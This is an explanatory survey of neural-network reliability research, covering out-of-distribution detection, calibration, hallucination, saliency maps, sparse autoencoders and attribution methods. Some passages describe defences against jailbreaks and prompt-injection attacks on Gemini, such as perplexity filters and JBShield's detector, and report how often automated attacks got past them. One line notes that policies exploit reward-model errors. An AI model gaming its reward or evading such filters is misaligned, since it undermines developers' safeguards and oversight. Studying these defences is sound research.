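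Academic papers, including the two from 2026, still report certified accuracy at a stated radius. Google instead reports attack success rates for Gemini.

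## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring confidence

A developer can try to find out when a model is likely to be wrong, instead of trying to make it right on every difficult input. The system can then decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Before 2020, some researchers worked on detecting inputs unlike the training data, and others on making a model's confidence match how often it is right.

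Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It is easy to confuse with several related tasks. The examples here assume a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs.

| Task | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Does the input come from a different distribution? | Flag a photograph of an aeroplane |
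| Anomaly detection | Is the input very unlike the other data, wherever it came from? | Flag the one hairless cat in the collection |
| Domain generalization | Does the model stay accurate on a new kind of data? | Label a cartoon cat as a cat |
| Calibration | Does confidence match accuracy? | Be right on 80 per cent of the photographs labelled with 80 per cent confidence |
| Selective answering | Which inputs should the system leave unanswered? | Skip the blurriest photographs to make fewer mistakes on the rest |

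Detection and generalization can conflict. A detector might flag the cartoon cat as foreign, while a classifier that generalizes well would simply label it.

### The maximum-softmax baseline

The term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Their detector needs no extra training. It takes the highest of the classifier's softmax probabilities,

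$$s(x)=\max_i p_i$$

and flags the input if $s(x)$ is below a threshold. The number is a poor guide to confidence on its own, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91 per cent. But unfamiliar inputs usually scored lower than familiar ones, and a detector only needs the order to be right.

Researchers usually measure how well a score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.80 and 0.60. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

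Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95 per cent for detecting unfamiliar inputs when a CIFAR-10 classifier was shown photographs of scenes, and the same figure when a classifier of film reviews was shown product reviews. Subtler differences were harder to detect. The AUROC was 75 per cent for newsgroup posts on topics left out of training, and 61 per cent for blogs given to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. The same confidence score also helped to predict mistakes on familiar inputs, with an AUROC of 93 per cent on CIFAR-10.

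### Distances and outliers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the network's activations instead of its final probabilities. Let $f(x)$ be the activations in the last layer before the label scores. For each class $c$, they computed the average activations $\mu_c$ over the training images, and for all classes together a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations normally vary. The score is

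$$M(x)=\max_c\Big[-\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)\Big]$$

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which accounts for how much activations normally vary. Suppose one activation has a variance of 4 and another, independent of it, has a variance of 0.25. An image that differs from the class average by 2 on only the first activation has a squared distance of $2^2/4=1$, while an image that differs by 1 on only the second has a squared distance of $1^2/0.25=4$. The second image is more unusual, even though it is closer to the average in Euclidean distance.

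In one test, the methods were used to detect photographs of house numbers, from the SVHN dataset, given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the softmax baseline detected 32 per cent of the house numbers and the distance alone detected 55 per cent. The full method, which combined several layers and slightly altered each image before scoring it, detected 96 per cent.

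Outlier exposure requires more training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed the classifier a large, varied set of outliers $x'$ and trained it to be unsure about them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[H(\mathcal U;f(x'))\big]$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a cross-entropy with the uniform distribution $\mathcal U$. It is lowest when the classifier gives every label the same probability.

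The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the classifier couldn't rely on memorising them. On CIFAR-10, training on outliers cut false alarms from 34.9 to 9.5 per cent, with the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images. On newsgroup posts, training on Wikipedia sentences as outliers cut false alarms from 42.4 to 4.9 per cent, with the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of unfamiliar text. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers learned to flag emojis too. Images distorted with noise didn't work as training outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

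### When foreign images look more likely

A generative model assigns a probability density to every possible image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this density can be high for unfamiliar images. Researchers had expected it to be low, and had proposed detectors based on that expectation since at least 1994.

Researchers trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured bits per dimension, which is lower for images to which the model assigns a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, while images of house numbers, a kind not in the training data, averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

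The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, one of them PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts tokens. The effect isn't symmetric, since Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap for a simplified version of Glow using the averages and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model.

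A biased coin gives some intuition for how an unfamiliar input can be so "likely". If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet a run of 100 heads would be very strange, because mixed sequences are vastly more numerous. Density measures how likely one exact outcome is, which is different from how typical it is.

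### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

In all these experiments, researchers could examine the training set. A frontier model has learned from trillions of mostly undisclosed tokens, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it has seen text similar to a given input. It also has no fixed list of subjects, so no input is clearly equivalent to a photograph from a class that an image classifier never learned.

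Unfamiliarity is also a weak guide to difficulty. A request for a limerick about a bakery that opened yesterday is new but easy. A question about an obscure person's birthday has a familiar form, but the model may have no information from which to answer it.

Recent surveys still treat detection as useful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the old definition, inputs that differ from the training distribution, and reports that fine-tuning a language model on a particular task can improve detection. One method it covers, by Zhang and colleagues, compares how likely a text is under the original model and under the fine-tuned one:

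$$\log p_{\text{original}}(x)-\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

A high value means that the text is plausible in general but unusual for the task. This measure makes sense for a bank's customer-service bot, but much less for a general assistant, whose task is to handle almost anything.

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) presents detection as a way to decide when a model should abstain, and mentions work that adapts an older detection score to reward models. "Unfamiliar input" has a clearer meaning for reward models because they are trained on a definite set of human comparisons, and policies are known to exploit their errors outside that set.

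In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the standard detectors even for images. A softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a Mahalanobis score measures whether its activations are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

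Larger models learn more of these differences, but the number grows slowly with size. On a hard ImageNet test, Li and colleagues trained a detector directly on the activations for both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with the largest model they tried, the detector's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They also found that outlier exposure cut accuracy by over 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images, whereas Hendrycks's group had kept the loss negligible on ordinary test images.

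The objection also applies to generative models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ came from elsewhere depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{elsewhere})/p(x)$, and a model of the training data estimates only the denominator. Zhang's comparison partly addresses this by using the original language model to approximate the numerator.

The argument convincingly explains why detectors fail, but a proxy can still be useful, and the 2016 baseline often was. Some apparent failures may also be harmless. Li and colleagues tested BART, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from two other datasets. With the usual threshold, it classified over 90 per cent of them as familiar. But one of those datasets has the same task and labels as the training data, so its confidence there may have been justified. Li and colleagues say that many users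 would prefer a model that handles such changes to one that flags them.

### Perplexity filters and trained classifiers

A perplexity filter is the nearest thing to a density detector that Google has tested on Gemini. Perplexity measures how surprising a text of $n$ tokens is to a language model:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Some automated attacks produce strings of unrelated tokens, which have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

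Shi and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold so that it would flag 1 per cent of harmless texts. Their best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In separate tests, the filter caught about 90 per cent of random-token attacks at the same false-alarm rate when it measured perplexity over 20 tokens at a time. Attacks written in natural language lack the spikes in perplexity that random tokens produce. Lowering the threshold to catch them would also block harmless code, web addresses and mathematics, which can have high perplexity.

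Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate produces a lot of false alarms. If one email in 1,000 carries an attack and the filter catches 90 per cent of attacks, then out of 100,000 emails it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. About eleven of every twelve alarms would be false.

This filter resembles the 1994 proposal to reject low-density inputs, but Shi and colleagues credit it to a 2023 paper on jailbreaks, and perplexity is a standard measure for language models. Without better evidence that the filter came from the earlier proposal, it doesn't count as transfer. Its weakness is related to what Nalisnick's group found, because a model can assign high probability to fluent text from any source. But the Gemini tests don't show that the model assigns higher probability to attacks than to ordinary emails.

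Trained classifiers, such as those that screen requests to Anthropic's Fable, look for categories that the developer has decided to block, rather than for unfamiliar inputs. They may block a familiar request for a software exploit and allow a bizarre but harmless one. Some use the model's activations, as the Mahalanobis score does, but that alone doesn't make them out-of-distribution detectors.

Classifiers that screen language model inputs share a limitation with an older approach in image recognition, which added an extra class for "anything else" and trained it on examples. Li and colleagues found that this worked only when the unfamiliar images resembled those examples. Shi and colleagues used a content-moderation model to look for prompt injection, and it raised many false alarms on harmless emails. They concluded that such classifiers need training on the narrow task.

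Research outside the frontier developers builds more clearly on the earlier detection work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites that work and applies the Mahalanobis score to a language model's internal features. Its reference set of "legitimate" prompts includes both harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones. A prompt far from all of these is probably a jailbreak, so the score detects the disguise, and the method relies on the model's ordinary refusal training to handle the harmful subject. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats next-token prediction as classification and adapts the old detectors to find mistakes in a model's reasoning. Its method needs only one sample of the model's answer and no extra training.

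Detection methods therefore carried over in altered form, but only with the third grade of evidence, outside application. There is no public evidence that any frontier developer screens inputs for unfamiliarity itself, and the classifiers developers describe are built to detect something else. Researchers still report AUROC, while Google fixed the false-alarm rate in its filter tests and reported how many attacks got through, which is more informative for choosing a threshold.

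### Calibration and temperature scaling

A detector ranks inputs, whereas calibration requires the numbers themselves to be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$, it is right on a share $p$ of the inputs to which it gives confidence $p$. To measure the shortfall, they sorted $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

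$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are their accuracy and average confidence. If a model answers 100 questions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, its calibration error is 0.20. If it answers another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, the calibration error over all 200 is 0.10.

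Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network from 1998 was well calibrated on a set of small photographs, while a more accurate network with 110 layers was badly overconfident. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can only reduce the loss further by becoming more confident.

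Their favoured remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on data held back from training. Changing $T$ doesn't change which score is highest, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

If the model that was 90 per cent confident and 70 per cent correct had two possible labels, its scores would differ by $\ln 9\approx2.20$. A confidence of 70 per cent requires a gap of $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$, which means dividing the scores by a temperature of about 2.6. The same correction would reduce a confidence of 99 per cent to about 85 per cent.

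This fixes calibration only for inputs like the held-back data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier experiments in which accuracy and calibration both got worse on shifted data, so confidence is least reliable where a warning would help most. Confidence can also be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gives 70 per cent confidence to every answer and gets 70 per cent of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

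### What post-training does to confidence

In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF can damage calibration while improving accuracy. Even so, GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 in one test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from American medical licensing exams, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96 per cent were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 at a similar level of confidence.

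The training objectives may explain the damage. In expectation, the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Reward training has no such property. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, where answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.7. Under the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 for illustration, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}$, or about 55. The probability of A rises to 99 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right.

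Experiments on open models partly support this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that pretrained models' confidence in the meaning of their answers was well calibrated, even when the wording varied, but that post-training or step-by-step reasoning could disrupt this calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), versions of Llama and Olmo trained with DPO had the worst calibration of those compared. Temperature scaling helped, and fine-tuning designed for calibration helped more.

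But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The post-trained versions had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC than the pretrained ones, across several model sizes and three ways of measuring uncertainty. Post-training therefore doesn't always make confidence estimates worse. The effect probably depends on the training recipe, and perhaps on whether researchers read confidence from token probabilities or ask the model to state it.

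When a chatbot writes "I'm 90 per cent sure", that number is part of its text and may have no softmax score behind it to rescale. Researchers can still treat the number as a score and apply the old corrections. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights on questions about medical images. For open-ended questions, the ECE of their stated confidence averaged 0.419. Platt scaling, an older method related to temperature scaling, reduced it to 0.042, while a variant of the prompt reduced it only to 0.356.

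Temperature scaling can be a poor choice for this. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated how emotionally intense texts were. Platt scaling reduced one measure of calibration error from 0.668 to 0.035, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.372. A likely reason is that dividing by a temperature can lower a stated 90 per cent towards 50 but never below it, which isn't enough for a model that is usually wrong. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can lower the confidence below 50 per cent.

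### Hallucination and the option not to answer

A calibrated model can still make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, mostly OpenAI researchers) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model with no information could give each of the 365 dates an equal probability and be perfectly calibrated, but the date it picked would almost certainly be wrong.

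Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the errors of a pretrained model:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or false, on an equal mix of both. The ratio $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For a birthday the model cannot know, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half and there are 364 wrong dates for one right one, so if $\delta$ is small, the error rate of the model's answers is close to 1. A related result is that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

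Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since a few extra hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh all the others.

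Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer scores zero. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. This rule works well only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. A model that is 90 per cent confident but right 70 per cent of the time would answer and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

Abstention is a form of selective answering, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried to predict a classifier's mistakes in 2016. Kalai and colleagues instead base their argument on learning theory and a 1953 method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Researchers still try to predict models' mistakes, but there is little evidence that today's work on abstention developed from out-of-distribution detection.

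The evidence that calibration research carried over is stronger than the evidence for detection research. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration, and its researchers still treat confident errors as an unsolved problem. Researchers still use expected calibration error unchanged. Temperature and Platt scaling have the third grade of evidence, and work on stated confidence applies them in altered form. There is no public evidence that any developer uses either method to correct the confidence that users see. The 2017 finding that larger networks are more overconfident did not carry over to pretrained language models, since *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that they were well calibrated, with no significant dependence on size.

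## Saliency maps and feature visualization

Before 2020, most research on explaining how image classifiers reach their answers followed one of two threads, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguish in *Feature Visualization*. Attribution tries to identify which parts of one input were responsible for the network's response, and usually shows the result as a heat map called a saliency map. Feature visualization generates examples of what some part of the network responds to in general. For a photograph of a dog, a saliency map might highlight the ears. A feature visualization would be a new picture, made for one internal unit, and might show only fur.

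Both rely on the gradient with respect to the input pixels, which attackers also use to build adversarial examples.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let $S(x)$ be a classifier's score for one label. The simplest saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to deep image classifiers in 2013, is the gradient itself:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Each pixel value gets a number for how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. This can mislead when the score has levelled off. Take an invented score with two pixels,

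$$S=\min(2x_1,\,1)+0.5\,x_2,$$

and an image in which both equal 1, so that $S=1.5$. The gradient is 0 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, which suggests that the first doesn't matter. Yet setting the first pixel to 0 would lower the score by 1, and setting the second to 0 would lower it by only 0.5.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\bar x$, such as a black image, to the real image:

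$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar x)\times\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the first pixel's gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1. The second pixel's gradient is 0.5 throughout. The attributions are therefore 1 and 0.5, which add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even when it is part of a black cat.

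Researchers proposed many variants. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, so it measures the contribution of internal units.

### Randomization tests

A cleaner saliency map isn't necessarily a better explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

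One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map after each step. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal as its weights are randomised. The other test used a second network, trained on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. That network can only guess the labels of new images, so a map that looks the same for both networks doesn't explain what the properly trained one learned about the labels.

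The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After Adebayo's group randomised several blocks of a large ImageNet classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. But the signs of the attributions had changed, and when the group took signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline persisted because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input. In MNIST, for example, background pixels are zero, so their attributions are zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape still appears.

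Other researchers questioned how much a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. This makes sense because a good map and an edge detector will both outline the object in an image that contains only one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomization, but found that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomized.

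These replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation in particular, but they don't justify judging a map by how it looks, which was the main practice Adebayo's group criticized. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a map is correct, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Researchers still run the tests on image models. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies them to a newer type of classifier.

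### Pictures made by optimization

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen unit respond more strongly. This is called activation maximization, and Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, the goal is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $R$ penalises unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty or some other constraint, the result is an image full of noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in the real world. *Feature Visualization* notes that these patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples.

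Much of the research was therefore about how to constrain the image. One can penalise fine-grained noise, shift and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive, or use a second model of what photographs look like. The last option gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the second model.

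Optimizing an image to activate a unit can separate causes from coincidences, because it adds only what raises the activation. Collecting the photographs that activate the unit most is simpler, but if they show dogs on lawns, the unit may be detecting the grass. Optimization usually produces a single extreme example, however, which can be misleading. One unit in GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied, seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different images, it turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. Among real photographs, it also responded to a spoon of a similar colour and texture.

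### From single units to circuits

Knowing what a unit responds to doesn't explain how the network uses it. Google acknowledged this gap in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which combined feature visualization with other techniques. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went further and studied the weights between units. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

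- Networks are made of features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. A direction may be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand as algorithms.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best-developed example was a family of units that detect curves, each at a different angle. Feature visualization was one of seven arguments for this interpretation. Photographs that activated the units contained curves, and as the researchers rotated such a photograph, one unit's response faded while the next unit's grew. The weights also showed how the network built curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors. Olah's group then used this understanding to set the weights of curve detectors by hand, and these detectors behaved much like the originals.

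Some units were harder to interpret. Unit 4e:55, which *Feature Visualization* had already described, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such units polysemantic. If two units have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature across many units, and called this superposition.

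### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Three features can share two neurons if each has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When only the first feature is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. Multiplying them by each direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero correctly leaves only the first feature. If the first two features appear together, both of their readings are 0.5, half their true strength. If all three appear, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when features seldom occur together, which is true of most subjects in text. Experiments on small artificial networks have produced superposition.

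A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features can lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron space, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have its own neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains this distinction and traces polysemanticity from image networks to language models. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Researchers later had GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but only 5,203 of the explanations scored well.

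A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It turns a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $a$ from that list:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_1a+b_1),\qquad \hat a=W_2f+b_2$$

A typical training loss is

$$L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most feature values at zero. In the two-neuron example, a well-trained autoencoder would output three numbers, one per feature. Anthropic trained large autoencoders of this kind on a language model in 2023. About 10 to 20 features were active at a time for a layer of roughly 500 neurons. *What are polysemantic neurons* quotes Olah, by then at Anthropic, as saying that superposition had become "primarily an engineering problem".

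Researchers still have to work out what each feature means. For text, they look at the passages that activate a feature most, or have a language model describe those passages. A textbook chapter also called *Feature Visualization* describes an earlier case, in which researchers studied activations on the training data and found neurons that fired in web addresses or at the ends of lines. Researchers don't interpret text features by optimizing an input, which is hard for the same reason that gradient attacks on text are.

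### Doubts about the features

Much of the recent criticism concerns whether autoencoder features reflect anything the language model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares the features with random baselines. It also cites a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features from transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights. If a method finds readable features in a network that has learned nothing, readability can't show what a trained network has learned. Adebayo's group had raised the same problem with saliency maps.

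The result is less damaging than it sounds, because a random network still carries information about which words it received. An autoencoder may correctly find a feature for a particular word there, much as an edge detector correctly finds edges, but it can't find anything that comes from training. Researchers therefore need to show how much better the trained model's features are than those from a random network.

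Reproducibility is another problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) cites work concluding that autoencoders don't find canonical units of analysis. If there were one true list of features, two competent attempts should recover much the same list. These findings therefore undermine the claim in *Zoom In* that features are the network's fundamental units, at least if autoencoders are the way to find them. But features that differ between autoencoders can still be useful.

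### Attribution patching and attribution graphs

Other researchers used activation patching to find which internal parts of a language model mattered for a particular answer. They ran the model on two similar prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They then reran the first prompt with one internal activation copied from the second, and measured how much less likely the model was to answer "Spain". A large drop meant that the original activation had helped produce the answer.

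This is a proper experiment on the model, but every activation requires its own run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that he developed at Anthropic with Olah and others. It estimates the effect of replacing the activation $n$ from the gradient:

$$\hat I=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\Big|_{n=n(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt being altered, $x'$ is the source of the new activation, and $L$ is the measure of the answer. Two runs and one gradient calculation give estimates for every activation. In a version of GPT-2 with 1,200 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), patching every head at each of 100 tokens would take 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, or roughly 1/30,000 as much.

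The formula is close to integrated gradients, with an internal activation in place of the pixels and the second prompt as the baseline. But it uses the gradient at only one end of the path, so it misses the same effects as the plain gradient. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that it often missed parts of attention whose softmax had levelled off. To address this, they recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model.

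Kramár's group also found that the estimate can fail when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises the measure by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the indirect effect is estimated as −0.99, an error of 10%, the total comes out as 0.01, a tenth of its true value. To reduce such errors, they repeated the calculation, each time removing the gradient through a different layer, and averaged the absolute values of the results.

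Researchers are still studying errors of this kind. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error on GPT-2, which suggests measuring a few components exactly and estimating the rest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags unreliable estimates and corrects only those. Nanda had called attribution patching useful but flawed, and meant it for generating hypotheses. *Weight Patching* (2026), which applies a similar approximation to a model's weights, also uses exact intervention for the final causal test.

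Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same calculation to score every link between components, and their method outperformed earlier automated methods of finding circuits. Attribution graphs combine this idea with sparse autoencoders or similar dictionaries of features. Each node is a feature that was active on one prompt, and each link has a weight calculated from gradients. If an earlier feature has a value of 2, and a later feature rises by 0.3 for each unit of the earlier one, the link contributes 0.6 to the later feature. The graph traces how the model reached one answer, but any flaw in the features carries through to the graph.

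### The Jacobian lens

A gradient on a single prompt describes only that prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic averaged gradients over many prompts to find out what an activation means in general. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the method the Jacobian lens. At each token, a language model keeps a long vector that successive layers update. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is that vector after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, they compute

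$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over 1,000 prompts, every position $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top of the list names words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

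In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

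A few of the lens's directions can approximate any one activation, but the part they capture never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations. This part still has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In another set of two-step questions, swapping this part of an intermediate concept changed the answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the much larger remainder.

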